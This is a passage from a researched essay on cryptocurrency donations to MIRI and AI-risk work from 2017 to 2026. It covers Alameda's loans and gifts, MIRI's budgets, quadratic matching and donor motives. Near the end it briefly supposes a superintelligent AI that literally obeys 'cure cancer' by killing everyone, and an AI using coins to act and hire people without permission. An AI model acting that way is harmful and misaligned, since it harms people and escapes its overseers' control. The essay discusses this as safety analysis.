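One month's interest was nearly twice what MIRI spent in 2017. Lenders usually charge such a rate when they see a good chance of default, and Alameda was a new firm with no track record. The rate mattered less to effective altruism than it would in ordinary business, because Tallinn was already giving away large sums and Alameda's founders planned to do the same. The interest partly determined who would choose the recipients.

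On 22 March 2018 Ding visited Alameda's office in Berkeley and told Bankman-Fried that he and Tallinn were calling in most of their loans and expected to be paid with interest. According to Semafor's sources and documents, Alameda had lost track of millions of dollars, recorded losses as profits and lost money through botched transfers of coins. Half of the staff left. In a spreadsheet from that May, Bankman-Fried put dollar values on the harm to employees and to the movement, and concluded that Alameda's net effect on the world had been close to neutral.

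Tallinn gave a different reason for recalling his loan. He told Semafor that he had never heard of any mismanagement and asked for the money back mainly because Bankman-Fried seemed to have found other financing. Tallinn knows his own motives best, but he was writing in late 2022, when nobody would have wanted a closer connection to Alameda. Both explanations may be true, since Ding delivered the message for the two of them and could have had worries that Tallinn didn't share.

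### What Alameda gave away

MIRI credits Alameda Research with $132,226 on its donor list but gives no date. MIRI lists donors as "past contributors" if less than $500 of their support came in the previous five years, and Alameda was in that group when MIRI updated the list on 30 April 2026. Nearly all of the money must therefore have arrived between the firm's founding in 2017 and the end of April 2021. It could have been one gift or several.

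It is unclear whether Alameda donated cryptocurrency. MIRI adds "via Bitcoin" to Marius van Voorden's entry but not to Alameda's. That omission doesn't settle the question, because MIRI also leaves the words out of the entry for Christian Calderon, who certainly gave bitcoin.

Alameda's gift to OpenAI probably came in 2018, since the trial report lists it among the major donors in its account of that year's fundraising. If so, the firm gave away a substantial sum in the year it lost half its staff and most of its largest loan. It may have recovered quickly, or Bankman-Fried may have given money away before he knew whether the firm could afford it, which would fit the poor records that Semafor describes.

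Other organizations in the same circle had less direct links to cryptocurrency fortunes, none of which was a gift of coins to the organization itself. The Center for Applied Rationality received grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which started with money from Tallinn. The Effective Altruism Foundation ran the project behind the poker players' bitcoin match for MIRI. Open Philanthropy used the Future of Humanity Institute as one of its examples in the Delo announcement.

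### Could the recipients have known?

FTX, the exchange that Bankman-Fried founded in 2019, collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted him of defrauding its customers. The scandal discredited Alameda as a donor, whatever the date of its gifts. A bankrupt US company can generally recover gifts it made in the two years before its bankruptcy, or four years under many state laws. Anything Alameda gave before November 2018 was therefore probably safe from recovery, but the undated money that MIRI received may have arrived later.

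Some people in effective altruism had seen warning signs years earlier. According to accounts relayed by Lopatto, MacAskill and another leader of the movement heard repeatedly in Alameda's first year or so that Bankman-Fried was untrustworthy and refused to adopt standard business practices. Alameda employees also took their concerns to the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit central to the movement. MacAskill raised the matter with Bankman-Fried but did not think it serious, according to a person who described their conversation to Semafor.

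So the information existed, but a charity not closely involved in these events would have struggled to get it. Tallinn had $110 million at stake and says he heard nothing. MIRI, with $132,226 to gain, had much less reason to investigate and no right to inspect Alameda's books. It might have heard rumors, because Berkeley's effective altruists were a small group and many of them knew people who had left the firm. But MIRI could not have learned from rumors of sloppy accounting that Alameda's founder would later defraud the customers of an exchange that did not yet exist.

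A charity in that position can protect itself better by limiting its reliance on any one donor than by trying to judge the donor's character. Alameda's total was about 6% of MIRI's spending in 2017. MIRI could have returned all of it without laying anyone off, while an organization that had built its budget around the firm would have faced a shortfall as soon as the gifts stopped.

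## How the boom and the price fall changed MIRI's budget, 2017–2019

The cryptocurrency boom as a whole changed MIRI far more than Alameda's money, which MIRI could have returned without laying anyone off. Contributions in 2017 were more than two and a half times those of 2016, mostly because of cryptocurrency gifts, and by 2019 MIRI was spending nearly three times as much as in 2017. These gifts shrank when prices fell, but MIRI kept growing because it had saved most of the boom money and Open Philanthropy increased its grants.

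### Three years of income and spending

| | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions | $2.28 million | $5.85 million | just over $5.1 million | $4.55 million |
| Share given in coins | not given | about 42% | 23% | not given |
| Spending forecast a year earlier | not given | $2–2.2 million | $2.8 million | $4.8 million |
| Actual spending | $1.76 million | just under $2.1 million | $3.75 million | $6.05 million |
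| Net assets at year's end | $3.10 million | $7.65 million | $8.91 million | $8.62 million |

The 2017 and 2018 figures for contributions, coin shares and spending come from MIRI's yearly reviews. The 2016 and 2019 figures for contributions and spending, and the net assets for all years, come from the tax data that ProPublica publishes. Net assets, which are what MIRI owned minus what it owed, are a reasonable proxy for its reserves.

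The two sources count contributions slightly differently. The 2018 tax return lists $5.52 million, about $400,000 more than MIRI's review, so the fall in contributions from 2018 to 2019 was probably closer to 18% than to the 11% in the table.

When cryptocurrency prices crashed in 2018, cryptocurrency gifts to MIRI fell by about $1.2 million. Total contributions fell by only about $0.7 million because other giving rose by roughly $0.5 million. MIRI concluded that 2017 had been an outlier in an otherwise steady upward trend.

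That conclusion looks less secure once Open Philanthropy's money is separated out.

| | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $0.5 million | $1.25 million | $1.4 million | about $2.6 million |
| All other donors | $1.8 million | $4.6 million | $3.7 million | about $2.0 million |
| Coin gifts among these | not given | about $2.5 million | about $1.2 million | not given |

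The 2019 column is an estimate that assumes Open Philanthropy paid the last $1.25 million of its three-year grant that year, plus half of a second grant. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) lists the second grant as $2,652,500 over two years and dates it to February 2019. MIRI seems to have counted each installment of such grants when it arrived, since its balance sheet had only $219,000 in pledges and grants receivable at the end of both 2017 and 2018.

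If the estimate is roughly right, donors other than Open Philanthropy gave MIRI little more in 2019 than in 2016, although MIRI's spending had more than tripled. Donations from the boom had paid for much of that growth, and Open Philanthropy alone was now covering a large part of the cost of sustaining it.

### How few gifts made up the coin totals

MIRI had 745 contributors in 2017, but the four coin gifts it lists for the year account for almost exactly the whole 42%:

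$1,010,000 + $764,970 + $367,575 + $295,899 = $2,438,444

These came from the anonymous investor in May and from Buterin, Calderon and the three sponsors of the poker match in December. Together they make up 41.7% of the year's $5,849,500.

The four largest coin gifts alone account for the 42% figure, but MIRI received other coin gifts that year. MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018) puts the coin share of the December campaign at 66%, or about $1,653,000. Adding the May gift gives about $2,663,000, which is 45.5% of the year's contributions and about $206,000 more than 42% would be. Rounding can explain only about $40,000 of the difference. MIRI most likely calculated the yearly share from the four largest gifts and left out van Voorden's $59,251 and the roughly $166,000 from smaller coin donors. The true share for 2017 was then at least 45%.

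In 2018, the Canadian investor's $1.02 million gift made up about 86% of the year's coin total. The rest seems to have come from many small donors. The copy of MIRI's 2018 return at Siviq lists 135 noncash gifts of "miscellaneous" securities worth $189,003, an average of $1,400. These were very likely coins, and the Canadian gift would not be among them, since it reached MIRI as a grant from a foundation. The two amounts add up to about $1.21 million, close to the 23% that MIRI reports.

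The fall in cryptocurrency's share of MIRI's income, from 42% in 2017 to 23% in 2018, reflects the decisions of perhaps half a dozen people rather than a market trend. If the Canadian investor had given a few months earlier, the share would have been more than half in 2017 and less than 5% in 2018.

### Rules for money that might not come again

In December 2017 MIRI had planned without counting on windfalls, and the boom carried it well past its target runway of a year and a half. At the end of 2017 its net assets would have covered 2.7 years at the budget planned for 2018:

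$7.65 million ÷ $2.8 million = 2.7 years

A year later MIRI (2018) used a simpler rule, which was to raise enough each year to pay for the next. It expected business-as-usual spending of $4.8 million in 2019, with a range of $4.4 million to $5.5 million, and had raised about $4.3 million by 25 November. The two targets for its winter campaign followed by subtraction:

$4.8 million − $4.3 million = $0.5 million

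$5.5 million − $4.3 million = $1.2 million

A weakness of this rule is that a one-time gift can cover a year of salaries, but the people hired with it expect to stay longer. The $4.3 million included the $1.02 million from Canada, which MIRI could not expect to receive again. Without that gift, the first target would have been about $1.5 million, and the campaign would have missed it by more than half a million dollars.

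In 2019, MIRI went back to basing its fundraising target on its runway. Its budget for 2020 was $6.8 million, and MIRI (2019) calculated that raising $1 million would leave it with cash reserves for 1.25 to 1.5 years. Under the previous year's rule, the target would have been nearly $3 million, judging by the contributions on its tax return. MIRI spent about $1.3 million more in 2019 than it took in, and drew on its savings to cover the difference.

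The reserves barely shrank in dollars, but they covered less and less time.

| End of year | Net assets | Next year's planned budget | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $7.65 million | $2.8 million | 2.7 years |
| 2018 | $8.91 million | $4.8 million | 1.9 years |
| 2019 | $8.62 million | $6.8 million | 1.3 years |

MIRI's own estimate of its runway at the start of 2020 was 1.2 to 1.4 years. The runway had halved in two years, almost entirely because the budget had grown. Growth was roughly what MIRI had raised the money for, and a charity with 2.7 years of spending in reserve will have trouble persuading donors that it needs more. But the larger budget used up most of the protection the boom had given MIRI against a bad year.

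Open Philanthropy's three-year grant of $3.75 million made this less risky because MIRI knew the dollar amount in advance and it didn't depend on cryptocurrency prices. But the grant stayed the same size while MIRI grew, so the yearly $1.25 million fell from about 60% of MIRI's spending in 2017 to 33% in 2018 and 21% in 2019. The second grant brought Open Philanthropy's share back up to about 43% in 2019, not far below its stated target of half the budget.

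MIRI also protected most of its savings from the crash by selling its cryptocurrency. At the start of 2018 it held $314,985 in "other securities", the category in which it had earlier listed its bitcoin. Even if all of that was cryptocurrency, MIRI had already sold the great majority of what it received in 2017. It held most of its reserves in cash and publicly traded securities.

Those securities also fluctuated in value. MIRI's net assets rose by $788,889 less in 2018 than its tax return would suggest, probably because the return leaves out changes in the value of investments that MIRI still owned. Cryptocurrency could account for at most half of this difference, because MIRI held so little of it.

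### What the extra money bought

MIRI spent about $950,000 more in 2018 than it had planned in December 2017. The plan already included Open Philanthropy's grant, so the unexpected money came mainly from the 2017 cryptocurrency gifts and the Canadian gift that followed. MIRI ranks recruiting as the largest use of the extra money, followed by offices and then higher salaries.

MIRI spent much of its recruiting money on eight workshops. It invited programmers and computer scientists to spend several days on AI risk and paid all their expenses. By the time of MIRI's yearly review, one participant from 2018 had joined full time, four had taken internships there, and about ten more had good prospects of joining within a year. Others had gone to work for other safety organizations.

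MIRI spent about $170,000 on internships. Nine interns stayed an average of two and a half months, so the cost was roughly $7,500 per intern per month. MIRI needed to pay well because it wanted engineers, who had other offers. By the following spring it had made formal job offers to two of the nine.

The new offices added about $300,000 to MIRI's spending. MIRI needed more room in Berkeley and found few suitable places. The best one was available from 1 November 2018, two months before MIRI could move in, and its open layout needed rebuilding. MIRI paid the rent for those two months and the cost of the renovation. It believed that on its original budget it would almost certainly have ended up somewhere much worse. This is the hardest part of the extra spending for an outsider to judge, because nobody can measure how much a quiet office helps people who do mathematics all day, though it may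 well help them.

Some of MIRI's staff had asked for low salaries to save it money, and MIRI now raised their pay. It could also afford to hire more senior people. In 2018 it hired Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell programmer, and in 2019 it paid him $428,513, more than three times what its executive director earned.

MIRI's account of the overspending includes $54,000 in grants to people retraining for AI safety work. That money came from $150,000 that Open Philanthropy had given for that purpose, not from the windfall.

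Hiring went fairly well. MIRI's goal from December 2017 was to add around ten research staff within two years. It had added only two by November 2018, and in its review of that year it expected to reach six to eight. By December 2019 it had added eight, including one person on a six-month trial. A ninth was due to start in February 2020, which would bring the research team to 20.

MIRI spent about $9.8 million over the two years, 56% more than the $6.3 million it had expected, and still hired slightly fewer people than planned. The money was not necessarily wasted, because most of MIRI's hires and job trials came from the workshops, and without them it might have found only four or five people. But the result suggests that after the boom MIRI lacked suitable candidates more than it lacked money.

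### The campaigns after the fall

MIRI ran two more winter campaigns before taking a long break from them.

| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised | $2,504,625 | $951,817 | $601,120 |
| Targets | $625,000, $850,000 and $1.25 million | $500,000 and $1.2 million | $1 million |
| Donors | 358 | 348 | 259 |
| Share from coins or coin holders | 66% | about 6% | not given |
| Poker players' match | $295,899 | $229,000 | none |

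The donor count for 2019 is too low because MIRI counts all anonymous donors as one, and it had many more of them that year. MIRI attributed the increase to new privacy laws.

In 2018 the campaign lost 62% of its money and only 3% of its donors, so the missing money must have come from large gifts. Nearly all of these had been in coins. It is tempting to go further and say that ordinary donors gave more than before, since 94% of the 2018 total is about $895,000 and gifts in ordinary money came to only about $852,000 in 2017. But that comparison is unfair to 2017, when the poker players paid their match in bitcoin. Counting the match on the same side in both years gives a better picture:

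| | 2017 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin gifts, without the poker match | $1,357,000 | $57,000 | −$1,300,000 |
| Everything else | $1,147,000 | $895,000 | −$252,000 |

The drop in coin gifts accounts for about 84% of the decline, and other giving fell by 22%. Buterin and Calderon together gave $1.13 million in December 2017, and nobody gave a similar amount in coins a year later.

Coin gifts also fell at the Tor Project, a nonprofit that runs a network for anonymous web browsing. In its preliminary figures for the same two years, income through a bitcoin payment processor dropped from $50,124 to $4,310, while gifts through its ordinary donation page stayed at about $154,000. Tor thought the lower price of bitcoin was the most likely reason. Tor's donors had no reason to respond to MIRI's research or hiring, so the drop supports the idea that falling prices reduced coin gifts generally.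 The drop of 91% was also larger than the fall in bitcoin's price from one December to the next, which was about 83%, so Tor's donors may have sent fewer coins as well as less valuable ones.

Matching money reduced the effect of the price fall on MIRI in 2018. It came to about $352,000, or 37% of the campaign total. The poker players supplied the most. MIRI's supporters also secured $40,072 from Facebook, which matched donations on the Tuesday after Thanksgiving until its $7 million pool ran out in the sixteenth second. Employers added over $62,000. There was also a smaller match in ether, which worked very differently.

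### How WeTrust matched ether

WeTrust, a San Francisco startup that built financial products on Ethereum, launched a donation platform in the autumn of 2018. According to The Daily Hodl (2018), it at first promised to match all ether donations to the chosen charities in full, up to $100,000, until 27 November. Campbell, in *WeTrust Spring to Match 100% of ETH Donations Through Giving Tuesday*, lists Vitalik Buterin among WeTrust's advisers.

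According to MIRI, the match that WeTrust actually ran depended heavily on the number of donors. It used a formula that Buterin had developed with Glen Weyl and Zoë Hitzig, now usually called quadratic funding. MIRI described this as the first use of the formula to match donations to nonprofits.

The calculation takes the square root of each gift, adds the roots together and squares the sum. If the gifts to one charity are c₁, c₂ and so on up to cₙ, then:

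total funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

match = total funding − (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

Suppose a charity's donors give four ether in all.

| Gifts | Sum of the square roots | Total funding | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gift of 4 ether | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Two gifts of 2 ether | 2.83 | 8 | 4 |
| Four gifts of 1 ether | 4 | 16 | 12 |
| Sixteen gifts of 0.25 ether | 8 | 64 | 60 |

A gift from a lone donor gets no match, while gifts from sixteen donors are matched fifteen to one. A sponsor with a limited pool can't pay such sums, so it reduces every charity's match by the same proportion.

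The formula is based on the idea that people give too little to causes that benefit many others, because each donor weighs the cost against only their own share of the benefit. Many small gifts are a sign of such a cause, so a cause that receives them gets more help.

The formula also matches small gifts at a higher rate. If the square roots of the gifts so far add up to S, a new gift of c increases the match by 2S√c. The match per ether given is 2S ÷ √c, so a gift of 0.1 ether is matched at about 3.2 times the rate of a gift of one ether. WeTrust offered a match rate of 450% on the minimum gift of 0.1 ether, so some of MIRI's supporters tried hard to work out which version of the formula it was using.

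MIRI won with 64 qualifying gifts totaling 147.751 ether. The runner-up, the Lupus Foundation, received 22 gifts totaling 23.851 ether. MIRI got over 91% of the matching money.

That percentage is good evidence that WeTrust really used something like the quadratic formula. If it had matched every ether equally, MIRI could have received at most 86% of the pool, even if the other sixteen charities had raised nothing:

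147.751 ÷ (147.751 + 23.851) = 86%

A match based only on the number of gifts would have given MIRI at most 74% of the matching funds. If all the gifts to each charity were the same size, the quadratic formula would have given MIRI about 95% against the Lupus Foundation alone, and the other charities could have lowered that share to a little over 91%.

One person can exploit this formula by pretending to be several donors. A donor who splits four ether among four wallets moves from the first row of the table to the third, and creating a wallet is free. MIRI refers to "qualified donations", so WeTrust presumably set some conditions, but a sponsor who uses this formula has to check identities more carefully than one who doubles each gift.

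The gifts and the match together brought MIRI more than $31,000 in ether. This was about 3% of the campaign's total, but probably over half of what cryptocurrency holders contributed to it. Dozens of people were still willing to give ether after it had lost most of its value, but their gifts didn't make up for the lack of a donor as large as Buterin.

### Weighing MIRI's explanations for 2019

The 2019 campaign raised 60% of its target. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* lists eight possible reasons without ranking them. A limited test is to ask which could explain the drop from 2017 and which could explain the further drop from 2018.

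Lower coin prices are the first of the eight explanations MIRI lists. Some donors had told MIRI that they were waiting for a better ether price before giving again. This is the most specific evidence MIRI offers for any of the explanations, although it could also have been a polite way to refuse. Later events mostly support the donors' account. In May 2021, with ether above $4,000, Buterin and one of the two anonymous investors gave again.

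But prices can't explain why 2019 was worse than 2018. Ether was worth more at the end of 2019 (about $126, calculated from its price a year later and the 472% gain CoinGecko recorded for 2020) than in the middle of the 2018 campaign, when it traded at $85. Coin holders also gave only about $57,000 in 2018, so even if they gave nothing in 2019, that would account for just 16% of the $351,000 decline.

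Matching explains much more of the decline. MIRI had three special matches in 2018 and one in 2019. The poker players' match alone was worth $229,000 in 2018, about 65% of the decline, and probably encouraged some people to give who otherwise wouldn't have. Facebook's match was slightly larger in 2019 than before, at $45,915. Counting the matched money, MIRI raised a fifth of its 2019 total in a single minute on the morning of the Facebook match.

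The effect of MIRI's secrecy on donations is harder to assess. MIRI had been publishing less of its research since early 2017, and in November 2018 it announced that it would keep results private by default. Several donors told MIRI that they disagreed with this or could no longer judge whether its work deserved their money. The policy could help explain why donations other than cryptocurrency fell in both 2018 and 2019. It may also have reduced cryptocurrency donations, since those donors could have had the same objections. If Open Philanthropy objected, it did not cut its support as a result.

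The tax change explains the peak better than the decline. Starting in 2018, a new law nearly doubled the standard deduction, the fixed amount that Americans can subtract from their income without listing their donations. Many people then got no tax benefit from an ordinary gift, or got one only by combining several years' gifts into one. December 2017 was the last chance to give under the old rules, so some donors had a reason to give early that was unrelated to cryptocurrency. When supporters asked whether to give now or later, MIRI had also tended to answer "now", and it suspected that this had brought some gifts forward to 2017 and 2018.

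Chance deserves more weight than its place near the end of MIRI's list of explanations suggests. MIRI estimated that one to four large donors strongly affect each campaign, and many of them give once or irregularly. In 2019 nobody gave more than $100,000. A single gift the size of Calderon's would have raised the total to about $969,000, just above the 2018 total.

The other two reasons are plausible but nearly impossible to measure. Some donors may have thought that an organization spending $6 million a year needed their money less. Others had worked in well-paid jobs to fund their donations, but had since left to work on the problems directly.

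Falling cryptocurrency prices probably caused most of the decline in donations between MIRI's 2017 and 2018 campaigns. They account for at most about $1.3 million, the entire drop in cryptocurrency gifts. The true figure is lower because some 2017 donors would not have given as much again whatever the price. The further decline in 2019 had mostly other causes. The price fall affected what MIRI could do even less than it affected fundraising, since MIRI's spending rose through both years.

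### The weak market of late 2025

MIRI then stopped running formal fundraising campaigns. *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024) attributes this to the large gifts of 2020 and 2021 and to reduced research ambitions while MIRI rethought its strategy. The next campaign, in December 2025, had a goal of $6 million. Donors gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million in matching funds.

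In June 2026 MIRI suggested that coin prices might be one reason for the shortfall. It noted that cryptocurrency markets had been down for much of the last quarter of 2025 and that donors with crypto wealth had historically given a lot in boom years.

MIRI's accounts give this only modest support. According to its *Financial Statements*, MIRI received $118,510 in donated coins in 2025, little compared with 2017, and only $9,998 in 2024, when ether never traded below $2,100. High prices alone evidently don't bring in coins. MIRI held no campaign in 2024, and donors may need to be asked. The accounts also don't identify donors who sold their coins first and gave dollars.

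The explanation fits even less well with a gift from January 2026, when an anonymous donor offered MIRI $2.9 million to complete the campaign's goal. This donor is probably the anonymous Ethereum investor whom MIRI lists just below Buterin among its largest donors, and who also gave in 2026. If so, someone with an Ethereum fortune gave more than all the campaign's other donors combined, excluding the match, only weeks after the weak quarter that MIRI thought had kept such people away.

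## Why cryptocurrency founders gave to AI risk work

Coin prices help explain when these donors gave and how much, but not why they chose AI risk. Someone with a fortune in ether could have given it to a hospital or a university, and MIRI's Canadian donor also gave to a charity that buys mosquito nets.

Most of the explanations come from observers. The donors themselves said fairly little in public, and some said nothing.

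| Donor | What the donor said | What others have to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | Money might stop meaning anything once human-level AI arrived | Whether the rise in ether led him to give more |
| Ben Delo | Humanity's long-term future was his priority, an idea he took from effective altruism | How much AI mattered to him compared with pandemics or nuclear war |
| Vitalik Buterin | Blockchain design and AI safety face much the same problem | Whether this was why he gave to MIRI |
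| Jed McCaleb | Little in 2013, though MIRI's director learned that he was a fan of its research | Why the research appealed to him |
| The anonymous Ethereum investors | Nothing | Everything |

Among the named donors, only Delo clearly made his fortune first and then looked for a cause. Tallinn was funding MIRI before Ethereum's network existed. In January 2015, months before the network launched, *Superrationality and DAOs* (Buterin, 2015) discussed an AI that makes paperclips. That same month, *The P + epsilon Attack (Precommitment in cryptoeconomics)* (DanielVarga, 2015) brought another of Buterin's ideas to LessWrong, a forum about clear reasoning and AI risk, and an account named "vbuterin" joined the discussion. Alameda's founders had also chosen their causes before they made their money.

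### A bitcoin millionaire who chose other causes

A list of donors to AI risk organizations can't show how common such giving was among the newly rich, so the Pineapple Fund is a useful comparison. In December 2017, the month of MIRI's record campaign, an anonymous early bitcoin holder who signed as "Pine" promised to give most of their coins to charity through the fund. Pine valued them at about $86 million and explained that they had "far more money than I can ever spend", according to Inverse.

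Pine's closing statement, which appears in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Pineapple Fund* (2022), gives the final total as 5,104 bitcoin, worth $55.75 million, for 60 charities. That is an average price of:

$55,750,000 ÷ 5,104 = $10,923

Bitcoin was worth $17,539 when Pine promised the $86 million, so the pledge equaled about 4,900 coins. Pine gave more coins than that, but the charities received $30 million less than the announcement suggested.

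Pine told Inverse that the priorities were medical research, wildlife conservation, human necessities, defense against sexual abuse, and digital advocacy. ArtsJournal's *Anonymous Bitcoin Benefactor Rains Millions On Surprised Nonprofits* describes a donor who was new to philanthropy, had no particular causes in mind at the start, and deliberately chose fairly obscure organizations, a preference MIRI would have fit well.

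Effective altruists tried to interest Pine in their causes. *We Could Move $80 Million to Effective Charities, Pineapples Included*, a post on their forum, urged readers to recommend effective charities in Pine's Reddit thread and nonprofits to apply. One reader emailed Pine about *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI. Another wrote to MIRI's director, Nate Soares, to suggest that MIRI apply, and learned that it already had.

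AI risk work apparently got nothing from the Pineapple Fund, which was run by an anonymous bitcoin holder called Pine. After the fund stopped considering applications, a reader counted $10 million in grants to organizations that effective altruists might claim as their own. Half of that went to research on psychedelic drugs, $2 million to research on aging, and none to AI risk. The count was incomplete, since another reader put one of the grants at $5 million instead of $2 million. But MIRI's list of donors who have given at least $500,000 includes no anonymous bitcoin holder, so MIRI can't have received one of Pine's usual million-dollar grants.

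MIRI received about $3.9 million in cryptocurrency gifts for 2017 and 2018, or 7% of what Pine alone gave away. DonorsChoose reports that a cryptocurrency company spent $29 million to fulfill every open teacher request on its classroom fundraising website. AI risk was therefore a minor cause among people with cryptocurrency money. The gifts look important because the field was tiny, and any explanation has to cover why perhaps ten people gave, rather than the behavior of cryptocurrency holders as a group.

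### Mailing lists, LessWrong and MolochDAO

The best-known explanation is that interest in cryptocurrency and interest in AI risk developed in the same places. In the 1990s the extropians, who hoped technology would let people live far longer and become far more intelligent, argued about the future on a mailing list. The cypherpunks, who wanted to protect privacy with cryptography, had their own mailing list. *Political, economic, and governance attitudes of blockchain users* connects cryptocurrency's ideals of privacy and autonomy to the cypherpunks' writings.

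Several people took part in both discussions. Hal Finney, Nick Szabo and Wei Dai all worked on digital money. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-founded MIRI, joined the extropians' list as a teenager. In 1998 Dai proposed b-money, a currency without a bank. Its users would go by pseudonyms, and each would keep a record of who owned what. Anyone could create money by solving a problem that required a lot of computation. The paper that introduced Bitcoin ten years later cites Dai's proposal.

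Finney was even closer to Bitcoin. Scott Alexander, a blogger popular with effective altruists, says in *The Inevitable Speech About Crypto* that Finney began trying to invent a cryptocurrency in 2004 and received the first Bitcoin payment from its pseudonymous creator, Satoshi Nakamoto. Finney and Dai both later wrote on LessWrong, which Yudkowsky started. LessWrong users were discussing whether to buy bitcoin by early 2011, when a coin cost 91 cents.

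MIRI has the best data on how much LessWrong mattered to donors. In early 2014 it asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they had first come across it, and about 35 people replied. About 70% of them had found MIRI through Yudkowsky's writing, 21 through his posts on LessWrong or an earlier blog and four through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, his fan fiction novel about a scientifically minded Harry. Nearly all gave partly because they thought MIRI's mission was highly important, and about half also mentioned its new focus on technical research.

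MIRI also found it very hard to win donors who had not already spent a long time around effective altruism, LessWrong's ideas about reasoning, or arguments about AI risk and human extinction. It decided to point most newcomers toward those communities first and ask for money later. If cryptocurrency holders had been as far from those communities as most rich people, they would probably have given MIRI very little.

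However, the survey covered donors of every kind and did not identify which of them held coins. It shows that Yudkowsky's readers gave to MIRI, which would have been true even if Bitcoin had never existed. The mailing lists are also weak evidence, because the people who connect them to Bitcoin are not those known to have made the large gifts. Buterin was a small child when the lists were most active. The later forum is a more plausible link for him, and his 2015 comments there are direct evidence of it. McCaleb and the anonymous investors may have read it too, but that is a guess.

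By 2019 the overlap included shared jokes and references. MolochDAO, a fund that opened that year to pay for work on Ethereum, took its name from Alexander's 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*. The essay uses a monstrous god from an Allen Ginsberg poem to represent situations in which everyone acts sensibly but ends up worse off. The Block's *The never ending conversation* (2019) quotes the fund's founding paper, which calls the name "an ironic joke" about the possible futility of trying to solve such problems. The founding paper attributes this reading of Moloch to Ginsberg, though it is much more Alexander's, and The Block's columnist couldn't see what the poem had to do with blockchains. MolochDAO's *Supplement to Whitepaper* also warns of the world becoming an "earth-scale computational paper clip machine", a standard image in writing about AI risk.

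People in this circle could talk about AI risk and still spend their cryptocurrency on software, though. CoinDesk's *Vitalik Buterin, Joe Lubin Back $700K Donation to Ethereum Project MolochDAO* reports that 22 founding members put in 100 ether each, and that Buterin and Lubin, another Ethereum co-founder, then gave 1,000 each. MolochDAO's first aim was to pay for the next version of Ethereum.

### Controlling something smarter than the rules

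A second explanation is that designing a cryptocurrency and making AI safe require similar thinking. A blockchain's designers have to assume that clever strangers will attack it for money. They write its rules in advance, which are hard to change once people depend on them.

Buterin's writing is the strongest evidence for this. In his 2015 essay, he asks why anyone would want a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), which runs on rules written in public blockchain code. He starts from a puzzle by Yudkowsky in which four billion people have a fatal disease, and the only cure is a substance that an alien AI wants for making paperclips. Each side can cooperate or take more for itself, which destroys some of the supply.

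| | People cooperate | People defect |
|---|---|---|
| AI cooperates | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | 3 billion lives, 0 paperclips |
| AI defects | 0 lives, 3 paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

People save another billion lives by defecting, whatever the AI does. The AI also gains another paperclip by defecting, whatever people do. So both defect, and each gets half of what it would have gotten if both had cooperated.

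Buterin looks for a solution in the economist David Friedman's argument that people find it hard to fake good character for long. If each side can partly read the other's intentions, both can follow the rule of cooperating with anyone who follows the same rule and defecting against everyone else. Buterin calls this superrationality.

The rule works only if the reading is accurate enough, and the payoffs in the table imply a threshold. Suppose each side independently judges the other correctly with probability p, and the AI follows the rule. If people follow it too, they save 1 + p billion lives on average. If they always defect, they save 3 − 2p billion. Following the rule is better when:

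1 + p > 3 − 2p, which means p > 2/3

People often misjudge each other, and large companies can use marketing to hide their intentions. A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) publishes its code, so outsiders can check what it will do, which brings their chance of predicting it correctly closer to 1. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) were studying closely related questions about how programs should make decisions.

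In *Why Cryptoeconomics and X-Risk Researchers Should Listen to Each Other More*, Buterin (2016) argued that AI safety and blockchain design both try to regulate a complex and clever system with a simple one that is hard to change afterward. He suggested that AI safety was about agents with an IQ of 150 trying to control agents with an IQ of 6,000, while blockchain design was about agents with an IQ of 5 trying to control agents with an IQ of 150. He thanked Tallinn for comments on a draft.

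Buterin's example was The DAO, a large investment fund on Ethereum. A few weeks earlier, an attacker had drained much of its money by doing something that its code allowed but its developers had not intended. Buterin compared this to telling a superintelligent AI to cure cancer and finding that it plans to kill everyone, which the instruction literally allows because dead people don't get cancer. If its designers forbid killing, it might freeze everyone instead.

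He also thought that the two fields could borrow each other's safeguards.

| Idea | On a blockchain | In AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Limited emergency powers | Curators who can stop an attack but can't do much damage themselves | AI that people can safely interrupt |
| Formal verification, or proving facts about code | Proof that a fund can't take a certain action in under seven days | Proof that a system's goals are free of certain simple bugs |
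| Binding commitments | Two DAOs that agree to pursue the average of their goals | Two AIs that make the same bargain |

The third idea came from AI safety circles, and Buterin, the inventor of Ethereum, thought DAOs could put it into practice. He was using ideas from AI safety in his own field more than a year before his gift of December 2017.

Buterin himself raised the objection that computer geeks who had liked one geeky topic might now simply be enjoying another. He argued that the connection was real, but both explanations could be true, and an essay can't show which one led him to give. He called the ideas in the 2015 essay "crazy" and wouldn't commit to even a 50% chance that they were right. He also conceded there that superrationality probably doesn't solve public goods problems, in which people benefit whether or not they pay. Research that prevents an AI catastrophe is a public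 good in this sense, so the theory gave him no reason to expect that DAOs would fund it.

The analogy has weak points too. When the 2016 essay reappeared on LessWrong five years later, one reader doubted that AI safety must depend on a simple, inflexible rule. Ethereum was also more flexible than Buterin's comparison suggests. In July 2016, most of its users adopted a change that returned The DAO's money, but nobody can count on a similar second chance with a superintelligent AI.

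Other readers considered the more awkward possibility that cryptocurrency could make AI more dangerous. A program can't easily open a bank account, because banks check identities, but it can hold coins, trade and hire people without anyone's permission. Someone who took both subjects seriously might therefore conclude that they should fund AI safety or stop building cryptocurrencies.

In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit linked to effective altruism, Buterin discussed defensive acceleration, his view that people should speed up technologies that protect them. The worst case he described was a sudden leap, such as an algorithmic breakthrough, that lets whoever finds it first pull ahead of everyone else and take over.

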